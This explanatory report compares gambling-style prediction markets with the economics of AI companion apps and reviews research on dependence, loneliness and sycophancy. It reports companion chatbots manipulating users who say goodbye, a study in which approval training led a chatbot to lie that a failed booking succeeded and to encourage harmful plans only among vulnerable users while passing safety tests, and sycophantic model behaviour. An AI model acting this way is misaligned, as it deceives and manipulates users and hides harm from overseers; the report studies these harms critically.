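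Europe had no licensed prediction markets in July 2026, according to Chepkova (2026) in *Europe Has No Licensed Prediction Markets. ESMA Just Raised the Entry Bar*. ESMA reminded firms that the binary options ban can cover event contracts. It added that a firm needs authorization to sell event contracts that count as financial instruments, even if all its customers are professionals, and that paying customers interest on their stakes does not exempt a contract from the ban. Britain also separates financial contracts from bets. The FCA's permanent ban covers contracts on financial and some climatic events, while gambling law covers those on sport and politics, according to the law firm Katten.

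### Who loses on prediction markets

As a group, traders on an exchange lose exactly what they pay in fees, because each winning contract has a losing one on the other side. If professionals make money, ordinary users as a group must lose more than the total fees.

Professionals do make money. In *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, Akey, Grégoire and colleagues analyzed 588 million Polymarket trades worth $67 billion. The top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of all profits. Three of the researchers said in an interview for Investments & Wealth Review's *Predictably Unprofitable* (2026) that about 40% of users were ahead. On the U.S. midterms, more than half of Polymarket's accounts lost money and the top 1% took 91% of the profits, or about $23 million, according to research described in CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds*.

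How people trade helps explain who wins. Successful traders on Polymarket tended to post an offer at a price they chose and wait for someone to accept it, while unsuccessful traders accepted whatever price was on offer. People who post offers as a business are called market makers. Traders who accept offers get a worse price in exchange for trading immediately, and they also seem to misjudge the odds.

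One common mistake is buying contracts that are very unlikely to pay. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) studied more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts and found that cheap ones won far less often than buyers needed to break even after fees. A 5-cent contract that pays $1 has to win 5% of the time to break even before fees. If it wins 3% of the time, the buyer's expected return is minus 40%. Another mistake is betting too heavily on "yes". *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (2026) studied 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found that traders did this in markets that mostly ended in "no", which gave market makers a surplus.

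The closest match to the old binary option is Polymarket's contract on whether the price of Bitcoin will rise or fall over the next five minutes. *Who Aggregates Information?* (2026) examined 738,393 trades in it by 15,134 accounts over about 24 hours. Market makers made $45,300, while retail traders lost $66,700. More than 90% of the regular market makers' profit came from holding contracts that paid out rather than from buying and selling them beforehand, so they made most of their money by winning the bets, much as binary options firms had.

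The disadvantage was much smaller, however. Retail traders lost about 0.6% of the $10.38 million traded, while ESMA's index option cost customers 10% of each stake and one European firm's options cost 17%. Competition between market makers probably explains most of the gap, since a binary options firm set its own prices and had no rival on its platform. One day's trading in one contract is a small sample, and the amount traded is not quite the same as the amount staked. But if the disadvantage is around 1%, the calculation used against binary options gives a much milder result. A customer making even bets would have about a 54% chance of being behind after 100 trades, compared with 86% at a disadvantage of 10%. After 1,000 trades the chance would be about 62%. A contract that restarts every five minutes offers 288 bets a day, so a determined customer could make 1,000 trades within a week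 or two.

Losses can be much larger when somebody interferes with the outcome. *Settlement manipulation* means pushing the underlying price just before a contract closes to turn a losing bet into a winning one. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) found that retail traders as a group lost an average of $4,715 per manipulated trading round, compared with $221 per normal round. The money went mostly to the manipulators in manipulated rounds and mostly to market makers in normal ones. The paper counted traders as manipulators only if they had made at least $2,000 in manipulated rounds, so we would expect this group to come out ahead. The figure for retail losses depends less on that definition. BaFin had worried that binary options firms would adjust the closing price to cheat customers. On an exchange, another trader can try to do the same thing.

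Estimates of total losses come from less neutral sources. The Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) gives its estimate in the title. The institute is a progressive think tank that favors stricter regulation, and its figure depends on how it separates ordinary users from professionals. Even so, half a billion dollars on one exchange since 2021 is large compared with the binary options trade, which ESMA estimated at no more than €250 million a year across the EU. Scripps News' *Nearly 8 in 10 prediction market users say they lost money* (2026) reports a survey in which the share of losers was about the same as for binary options. People misremember their gambling results, so trading records are more reliable. These suggest that about 60% of Polymarket users fail to make a profit, and more than 70% of Kalshi traders lost money over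 six months, according to The Business Index.

### Does it matter that the exchange takes no side?

When operators no longer profit from customers' losses, customers seem to get much better prices on each bet, and the operator has no direct reason to misreport results. Most users still lose, because better-equipped traders replace the operator on the other side of their bets.

ESMA's exemption for hedged binary options would not cover a five-minute contract on an exchange, because it also required a term of at least 90 days. The minimum term was meant to reduce rapid, repeated trading, which exchanges have no reason to discourage.

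An exchange that charges for each trade earns more when people trade more, whether they win or lose. In the five-minute Bitcoin contract, traders who accepted a price paid a 1.8% fee, and the market makers who offered it paid nothing. The exchange's income therefore came entirely from the side with the losing customers, even though the exchange never bet against them.

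## Do AI companies earn more when users become dependent?

Like a prediction market, an AI company may gain when a customer comes back more often, whether or not the customer is better off. How much it gains depends on how it charges and on the cost of computing, which a betting website barely has. Every chatbot reply adds to that cost, so someone who chats all night costs more to serve than someone who asks one question a week.

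### What a heavy user is worth

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each reply costs the company 0.2 cents. A light user who sends 300 messages a month costs 60 cents to serve, and a heavy user who sends 3,000 costs $6. The company's profit or loss on each user depends on how it charges.

| How the company charges | Light user | Heavy user |
|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription of $10 | $9.40 | $4.00 |
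| Advertising that earns 0.25 cents a message | $0.15 | $1.50 |
| Advertising that earns 0.1 cents a message | −$0.30 | −$3.00 |
| In-app currency (light user buys none, heavy user spends $25) | −$0.60 | $19.00 |

Under a flat subscription, extra messages add costs but no revenue, so the ideal customer pays every month and hardly opens the app. The company can still gain from heavy users if they keep paying for longer. If a quarter of light users cancel each month, they stay four months on average and bring in $37.60 each. If 5% of heavy users cancel each month, they stay 20 months on average and bring in $80 each. De Freitas and colleagues note that companion apps lose many of their users over the long run, which makes the ones who stay more valuable.

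Under a flat subscription, an AI company profits from emotional dependence mainly when that dependence keeps a user from canceling. People can also use AI heavily without becoming dependent on it. A novelist, for example, may send thousands of messages and stop when the book is finished.

With advertising, a company profits from heavy use only if the ads earn more than the replies cost. Every extra message then adds profit, whether or not the user is glad to have sent it. Otherwise, heavy users make the losses worse. Cheaper computing can turn those losses into profits without any change in the advertising. If a reply cost 0.05 cents, the weaker ads in the table would also make money on every message.

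In-app currency most resembles gambling because a user's spending has no fixed limit. Suppose that 95 of 100 users buy nothing, four spend $10 each and one spends $200. That one person supplies 83% of the revenue. As with gamblers, nobody could tell from this share alone whether the big spender was in trouble or could afford it.

Usage fees can give an app and its model supplier opposing incentives. Suppose the companion app rents its model from a supplier that charges 0.2 cents a message and spends 0.1 cents producing it. The supplier makes $3 a month from the heavy user and 30 cents from the light one, while the heavy user's extra messages reduce what the app keeps from the subscription.

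### Character.AI's finances

Character.AI had millions of users but still lost money. Its developer, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) is about computing costs that rise with every conversation.

Character.AI's chief executive, Colin Adams, described the company's finances in a court declaration. Koebler (2026) reported on it in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) summarizes the figures. Computing costs averaged $13.8 million a month in 2024, $10 million a month in 2025 and about $7 million a month in the first eight months of 2026. Subscriptions never brought in more than $2.8 million a month. Revenue from all sources peaked at $5.3 million a month, which would not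 have covered average computing costs in any of those years.

At the full price of $9.99, $2.8 million a month would come from about 280,000 subscribers. State attorneys general put the number of American accounts at more than 21 million. Many are presumably dormant, but most active users must have been paying nothing. Until the company introduced advertising, heavy users on the free tier brought in no revenue.

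Character.ai cut its computing bill by moving to cheaper chips and adapting freely available models instead of building its own. It also tied revenue to use by introducing in-app advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026. Advertising revenue rose from $0.5 million to $2.5 million a month in 13 months, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*. That covered only about a third of the computing bill, and in August the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

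These figures are evidence against the simple claim that engaged users are profitable, but the company could still have had a reason to want engagement. Investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023, before it had advertising or in-app purchases. A company that hopes to raise money based on the size of its audience can gain from heavy use even while it loses money on each conversation.

Harm to users also cost Character Technologies money. Families sued the company, claiming that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using its app, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" for its difficulties. Koebler reported that the company itself said the business would have been unsustainable even without the legal costs.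 Binary options firms collected their customers' losses as revenue, whereas Character Technologies faced legal claims over the harm. But the harm led to legal costs only after families sued, and a less visible harm might never have cost the company anything.

*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), released by the company on 2 December, reports the results of its bankruptcy auction. A new company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the app, the brand and the models with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. Disney won a license to some of Character.ai's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. The sales need court approval, and the hearing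 is on 7 and 8 December.

Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, is backing the buyer, and that 42 attorneys general had moved to block the sale because of the intimate conversations children had had with the chatbots. The company replied that the buyer would keep running the app and was not a data buyer, and that no accounts of users under 18 would transfer. The cash price comes to between $1 and $1.50 per American account. The buyer evidently does not expect a large profit from the average user, although the price may also reflect the legal risk of running the app.

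### What the companion app audit found

The May 2026 audit of five companion apps by Rauh and colleagues is the best evidence on whether such apps are designed to encourage heavy use, which Character.AI's finances don't show.

The researchers listed more than 130 apps and chose the five with the most users among those that focus on simulated relationships and let people customize their characters. One researcher used each app, following a three-stage script. They first signed up, then explored everything available without payment, and finally bought in-app currency and a subscription, tried the paid features and canceled. The script also included leaving the app alone for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see what notifications arrived. For the second and third stages, two researchers independently marked up the recording of each app, then compared notes.

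Researchers recorded 276 dark patterns in Replika and other apps. Of these, 87 hid or distorted information, 100 manipulated how the app presented choices, and 89 were of other kinds. More than half of the patterns involving choices were lopsided designs, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny "X". Replika had 50 patterns in the first two groups combined, and the other apps had 31 to 37 each.

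Many of these patterns are ordinary sales tricks. An unclear price may win a subscription, but it doesn't make anyone attached to a chatbot. The features most relevant to dependence connect the relationship to spending or to repeated use:

- In Linky, Paradot and Replika, reaching a higher relationship level unlocked features such as greater "intimacy".
- Linky let users spend in-app currency to draw cards of varying rarity at random, much like a loot box.
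- Linky put its free daily currency on the subscription page, so that people collecting it would see the offers each day.
- Replika showed the user's character in the background of its subscription screens, and the character responded warmly to purchases.

All five apps sold in-app currency, which makes it harder for users to track how much real money they spend and can leave them with an unspent balance that gives them a reason to return. When the researchers told the characters they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app, Nomi's character asked them not to go.

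The audit shows that the apps have the means to turn attachment into spending, but it can't show how much spending results, because the researchers did not observe real users. Their definition of a dark pattern does not require the designer to have intended harm, and their count treats trivial and serious patterns equally. They also compared their findings with Google Play reviews, drawn from a set of almost 14,000, and found similar differences between the apps. Reviewers' complaints included subscriptions that did not deliver the promised features. This is bad treatment of customers, but it does not necessarily mean that those customers were dependent.

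### What happens when users say goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues tested a more specific tactic, manipulative replies to users who say goodbye. They had a language model play the user, hold a conversation of four exchanges with each app's chatbot, and then say goodbye. Two of the researchers read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into types. Across five of the six apps, 37% of the replies to these goodbyes were manipulative. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, gave no manipulative replies, so the rate for all six was 31%.

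Among the other five apps, PolyBuzz's characters gave manipulative replies to 59% of goodbyes, Talkie's to 57%, Replika's to 31%, Character.AI's to 26.5% and Chai's to 13.5%. De Freitas and colleagues see Flourish as a sign that design goals make the difference, since it is a public benefit corporation and was the only one of the six without paid add-ons, but one app is weak evidence for that. Chai had the lowest rate of the five even though its developer has published its methods for training chatbots to prolong conversations, so training for engagement apparently doesn't always produce this tactic.

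To test whether the tactic works, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion replied to each person with a message chosen at random, either neutral or one of five manipulative types modeled on the real apps, and the person could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read the same kinds of reply and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

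| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| The chatbot has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| The chatbot grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| The chatbot demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| The chatbot complains that it is too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
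| The chatbot claims to need the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral one, but those who stayed did not enjoy it more. Curiosity explained the effect of the hint about one more thing. Anger partly explained the effect of the other replies, as people wrote back to object. In the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, about three-quarters of the participants repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were just being polite to the chatbot.

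The reply that kept people longest was a hint that the chatbot had something more to say. People minded it least, and it did not increase their intention to quit, so neither users' complaints nor the company's own figures would be likely to reveal a problem. Clingy or threatening replies might drive subscribers away, so a firm that watched its cancellations would have a reason to remove them. A third experiment found that the hint worked as well after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15, so it did not depend on a long relationship with the chatbot.

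The extra minutes have very little direct financial value. In the invented example, the hint's 3.4 extra messages would cost a company without advertising about 0.7 cents. With the more lucrative advertising, they would earn about $1,700 in profit per million goodbyes. Many people also leave without saying goodbye, and only 11% to 23% of conversations in three sets of real chatbot conversations contained a farewell. The tactic would matter commercially if it made people return more often or stay subscribed longer, but the experiments did not test this. The participants were also doing a paid task, which may have made them more patient than people using a chatbot in everyday life.

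### How training on approval can produce manipulation

De Freitas and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had written these replies into their chatbots' instructions or training had produced them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed with simulated users that training can produce manipulation that nobody asked for.

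Researchers started with a small chatbot that its maker had already trained to behave safely. Another language model played the users and rated the chatbot's replies thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained the chatbot toward the approved replies, had it talk to the simulated users again, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving.

Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging drug use among people who seemed to want encouragement. In another setting, the chatbot's travel-booking tool returned an error. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. The same thing happened with larger models of up to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model).

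The most worrying result came when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful replies. The chatbot learned to recognize those users from details in their conversations and encourage their harmful plans, while behaving well with everyone else. To see why training leads to this, suppose that most users approve of honest advice 70% of the time and of harmful encouragement 10% of the time, while the vulnerable 2% approve of honest advice 20% of the time and of harmful encouragement 90% of the time. The chatbot then gets the most approval by being honest with most users and encouraging the vulnerable 2% in their harmful plans.

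- A chatbot that is honest with everyone earns approval 69.0% of the time.
- A chatbot that encourages everyone earns approval 11.6% of the time.
- A chatbot that encourages only the vulnerable users earns approval 70.4% of the time.

If the chatbot had to treat everyone alike, honesty would earn by far the most reward. Once it can tell users apart, treating them differently earns slightly more than honesty, and training favors whatever earns more. The gain is small, but nothing in the ratings offsets it. A companion chatbot that remembers its users has plenty of information for telling them apart.

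The remedies Williams and colleagues tried were disappointing. Adding standard safety examples, which made up three-quarters of the training data in some runs, did little to reduce the harmful behavior but improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and started talking people out of the trip. The manipulative chatbots often passed standard tests for flattery and offensive language.

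All the users in the experiment were simulated. The researchers designed them to reward bad behavior and admitted that one of the four settings was unrealistic. The models were also far weaker than current ones. The researchers argued that the result needs only a small minority of real users to reward harmful replies, which is plausible. But approval from simulated users is weak evidence about revenue, and the experiment didn't measure whether anyone would have used the product more.

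Five months later, OpenAI's sycophantic update to ChatGPT provided a case with real users. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it would change the model's training and standing instructions to steer it away from flattery. This case was easier to notice than the earlier one. The flattery was obvious enough for OpenAI to act within days, but a model that misbehaved with only one user in 50 could stay in service much longer, because average ratings and most users' experiences would look normal.

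*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists engagement targets among the possible causes of harm from AI companions, along with commercial incentives, training data and rushed product design. It presents these links as hypotheses for others to test. A company can also make a clingy chatbot by accident if it trains the model on enough clingy dialogue.

### What companies say about their targets

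Some developers, including Chai's, have openly aimed for engagement. Knox and colleagues cite XiaoIce, an AI companion with millions of users, as another product whose developers explicitly optimized it for engagement. In its bankruptcy filings, Character Technologies called its product an entertainment platform and pointed to its "large and engaged user base".

OpenAI, by contrast, denies that it measures success by time spent, though it tracks return visits.

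Internal documents would be more informative than these statements. Examples include a target for average session length or a record of managers overruling a safety concern because a change had raised retention. Lawsuits can force companies to hand over such documents. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* against Character Technologies and its two founders could do so, though it is unclear how the bankruptcy will affect the lawsuits against the company.

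### The missing figure

No public account-level data show what share of any AI company's revenue comes from dependent users. Gambling researchers have linked spending records to surveys, but nobody outside the AI companies has been able to do the same for AI products.

Even if every subscriber pays the same price, dependent users can supply a disproportionate share of a company's revenue. Suppose that 30 of an app's 1,000 users are dependent, and that 30% of them subscribe, compared with 2% of the others. The app would then have 9 dependent subscribers and about 19 others, so 3% of its users would supply nearly a third of its revenue. If dependent users also cancel less often, their share would grow over time. If they are no more likely to subscribe than anyone else, their share would be about 3%, and the company would have little financial reason to keep them dependent. Public evidence does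 not show which case is closer to the truth.

Records used to settle this question would have to cover many months, since a single month would miss the value of a subscriber who never cancels. Character.AI's records could supply part of the evidence, but they will pass to a private buyer if the court approves the sale. The attorneys general object to the sale because the chats are so personal, and users could fairly object to researchers reading them too. Much of the research could be done without the chats, by linking payment and usage records to a survey that users had agreed to answer.

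## Does heavy use of AI companions harm people?

Binary options firms' records showed how much money each customer lost. Harm to chatbot users isn't recorded this way, so researchers rely on what users report about themselves. Heavy users tend to report more loneliness, less time with other people and stronger attachment to the chatbot than light users do. Chatbots may be making people lonelier, or lonely people may be using chatbots more. The best way to tell is a randomized trial, which assigns people to treatments by chance.

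### A month of ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial that the MIT Media Lab ran with OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to discuss set personal topics, set impersonal topics or anything they liked. They measured loneliness, socializing, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences.

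People who talked to the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable than people who talked less, even after the researchers adjusted for starting scores. The link was strongest for dependence. But participants chose how long to talk instead of being randomly assigned a time. Few people used it heavily. The average was 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged about 28.

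The findings on the randomly assigned voices and topics changed between versions of the paper. In March 2025 the researchers reported that voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users who had spent the same amount of time with the chatbot. That comparison is unreliable because the voices led people to use the chatbot for longer, an average of 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text. At six minutes a day, it compares typical users of the engaging voice with unusually keen text users. The revised paper reports no significant effect of the assigned voices or topics.

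The trial had no group that went without a chatbot. Loneliness and socializing both fell very slightly over the month, and the researchers noted that holidays or the season could explain the declines.

### Warmer chatbots and attachment

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot's manner creates attachment. They trained an adjustment to the numbers that an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, computes internally as it processes text. Adding the adjustment made the model joke, claim feelings and show an interest in the user, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. They varied the adjustment's strength to produce five versions of the model, like doses of a drug.

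They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one of the versions and to discuss either personal matters or politics. Participants talked to their assigned version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones, in points on a 0-to-100 scale.

| Outcome | Warm versions minus cold versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
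| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

The warm versions were 11 points more engaging in the first conversation but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. But sadness at the end of conversations increased, mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. Addiction researchers call this a split between liking and wanting.

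Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which they called a signal of dependency. They estimated that this pattern was about 4 percentage points more common with a warm chatbot than with a cold one, and about 9 points more common when warmth was combined with personal conversations. The pattern is based on trends in people's ratings over four weeks and is not a diagnosis.

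None of this showed up in people's general health. Emotional health in the warm and cold groups differed by 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of error of ±0.05. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average.) This is strong evidence that a chatbot's warmth has almost no effect on the average person's emotional health within a month. People who discussed personal matters ended up slightly worse than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

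People became most attached to a moderately warm version of the AI, and the warmest version put them off. The median model released in 2025 was slightly less warm than the version that produced the most attachment.

Because participants were randomly assigned to the versions, the trial shows that a warm manner causes attachment. It cannot show whether two hours a day is worse than ten minutes, or whether using a companion is worse than having none, since everyone in the trial had one. The researchers also ran a study in which 1,506 people had only one conversation, but people were not randomly assigned between the two studies.

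### Why heavy users would be lonelier anyway

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 people are lonely, and that half of the lonely people and a tenth of the others use an AI companion heavily. Of the 180 heavy users, 100 (56%) are lonely, compared with 12% of everyone else. A survey would find that heavy users were more than four times as likely to be lonely, even if the companion had no effect on anyone.

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. The results depended on how loneliness was measured. On a single question about emotional isolation, people whose social chatbot use increased became lonelier afterwards. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but their chatbot use did not significantly predict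 how connected they felt afterwards. Both findings could be true, in which case loneliness and chatbot use would reinforce each other. The researchers urged caution because their analyses were exploratory, according to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of the companion app Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier use at the start had no significant direct link to well-being a year later. The researchers did find an indirect link, in which people who were still using the chatbot intensively spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others reported lower well-being. Multiplying the two links gives a tiny difference of about 0.02 standard deviations in well-being for each standard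 deviation of use.

Zhang and colleagues measured chatbot use and time with others in the same follow-up survey, so they can't tell which came first. People may turn to a chatbot because their friends have moved away. The survey also lost 63% of its participants, and the most intensive users were less likely to return. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but the correction may not have been enough if the people who fared worst dropped out.

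### What happens when people stop

Researchers can test the effect of chatbot use itself by taking the chatbot away. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one or fourteen days, assigned at random. A browser extension blocked more than 30 services, and the researchers checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages.

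Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile for loneliness to about the 46th. The gap was still there two weeks after the trial. People in the fourteen-day group also saw more people in person and reported more social support. Some asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking ChatGPT. The group's mood and general well-being did not change significantly.

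This is better evidence of a causal effect than any survey, but it is not very strong. The effect was a third of the size the researchers designed the trial to detect. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out by the final survey, compared with 14% of the fourteen-day group, and everyone knew which group they were in. A statistical correction for dropouts gave similar results.

The trial is also weak evidence about companions. The most frequent reason for using ChatGPT was productivity for 84% of participants. All participants were willing to quit for $40 a week, so the sample probably excluded anyone deeply attached to a chatbot. Heavier daily users did not benefit more from stopping, although people with older accounts did. If harm rose steadily with time spent, the heaviest users should have gained the most. But participants reported their own daily time, and errors in those reports could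 hide a real pattern.

### People who feel better

Some experiments have found that companions relieve loneliness. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. The relief recurred each day over a week. De Freitas, who led the study of chatbot goodbyes, also worked on this paper.

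The benefit seems weaker over longer periods. According to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness over time more than a highly supportive chatbot did. The review also describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day. Chatting had no significant effect on social health. In Kirk's trial, people felt better right after talking to a warm chatbot than to a cold one, but this advantage shrank over the month.

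Older people who live alone may have more to gain. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a study of 291 older adults living alone, in which frequent users of an AI smart speaker were less lonely after two months. The experimental evidence is thin. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pooled three randomized trials with 190 participants in total and estimated that loneliness fell by 0.67 standard deviations. The margin of error ran from a reduction of 2.57 to an increase of 1.23, so the true effect could be a large benefit, no benefit or serious harm.

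Users often report that AI companions help them. In Maples and colleagues' 2024 survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 3% said the app had halted their suicidal thoughts. Such reports deserve the same weight as individual users' reports of harm, because neither kind can show what would have happened without the chatbot.

Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that Replika users' Reddit posts contained more signals of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of comparison groups. In interviews, 18 users of AI companions often said that they had turned to one when they were lonely or grieving, or after a breakup, and found it a place to open up. The groups were matched on their earlier posts, but matching can't account for an event that coincides with the start of chatbot use, such as a bereavement, which could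 also explain the distress.

### Flattery and judgment

Sycophancy is easier to study because researchers can switch it on and off. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, which was randomly assigned either to affirm what they had done or not. On a seven-point scale, people with the affirming chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right than the others did, and half a point less willing to apologize, put things right or change their behavior.

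The effects were larger in a second experiment, in which 804 people imagined themselves in conflicts where online readers had judged the narrator to be wrong. The flattering reply raised their belief that they were right by two points. In the version published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,405 people and find that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

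These experiments measured what people intended to do, not whether they apologized. Part of the gap may also come from the comparison chatbot. In the imagined conflicts, its answers agreed with the readers who thought the narrator was wrong, so it may have lowered people's confidence while the flattering one raised it. The "dependence" in the title means trust in the chatbot and willingness to use it again, which is much milder than emotional dependence.

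In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one, which avoided the problem of the critical chatbot. The study included 1,364 American adults and lasted three weeks, during which those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas. People with the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral one (0.20 standard deviations lower). Those with the flattering chatbot did not spend less time with others, and their mood was no different, but they had become almost as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family.

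The researchers chose topics where agreement could do damage, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. Everyday conversations would probably show smaller effects.

People liked the flattery. In another of the team's experiments, 500 people tried three unlabeled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. They said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. In Cheng's experiments, people rated flattering replies about 9% higher in quality.

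### Is it addiction?

Some users say that they are addicted. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analyzed 334 Reddit entries and distinguished three patterns:

- In escapist roleplay, users lose themselves in fictional worlds that they create with the chatbot.
- With a pseudosocial companion, users treat the chatbot as a friend or partner.
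- In an epistemic rabbit hole, users can't stop asking questions and following up the answers.

The distinction is useful in practice, since replacing the chatbot with another activity seemed to help people with the roleplay pattern more than others. But the researchers searched for words such as "addiction", "hooked" and "obsession", so they found people who already saw their use that way, and their data cannot show how common the problem is.

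Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Frictionless Love*, collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities, extracted 8,207 descriptions of interactions with AI companions and sorted them by the role the chatbot played. They looked for six signs that psychologists use to identify behavioral addictions: the behavior dominates a person's thoughts, changes their mood, takes up more and more time, causes distress when it stops, damages other parts of life and returns after attempts to quit.

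Chatbots that acted as romantic partners were often associated with changes in mood (38%) and strong attachment (15%). Disruption to the rest of life was more frequent with chatbots that acted as coaches (25%) or guardians (19%), which suggests that a practical role does not guarantee safety. Reported benefits slightly outnumbered reported harms, 11,245 to 10,852.

These counts are of posts rather than people. About 62% of the posts came from a single Replika forum, and the researchers took only popular posts from the Character.AI forum. People whose use is uneventful have little reason to write about it. The researchers inferred signs of addiction from the posts and did not diagnose anyone.

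Shen and colleagues report that critics of the term "addiction" see too little evidence of lasting consequences or of people who can no longer function. The World Health Organization's definition of gaming disorder requires loss of control, growing priority over other activities and continuation despite harm, typically for 12 months. The chatbot trials lasted a month or less, too short to meet that standard even if some participants were becoming addicted.

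Some evidence counts against addiction. Four weeks after the 21-day trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. In Zhang's survey, 108 of the 439 Character.AI users who returned had stopped using chatbots within the year. Drugs are usually more addictive at higher doses, but Kirk's warmest chatbot produced less attachment than a moderately warm one. On the other hand, wanting something more while liking it less is a well-known feature of addiction, and many of the Reddit accounts describe repeated failures to quit.

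Calling heavy use an addiction seems premature for most users and plausible for a few. Gambling researchers can use the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI), whereas chatbot researchers have proposed several scales for dependence without agreeing on a definition. AI researchers have also given the subject little attention. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found 10 on threats to users' thinking or mental health.

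### Rare harms and the lawsuits

Severe harm may be too rare for trials to detect. If none of 2,000 participants comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 670, by the usual rule of dividing three by the number of participants. Researchers also monitor participants and stop a trial if something goes wrong, which an app may not do.

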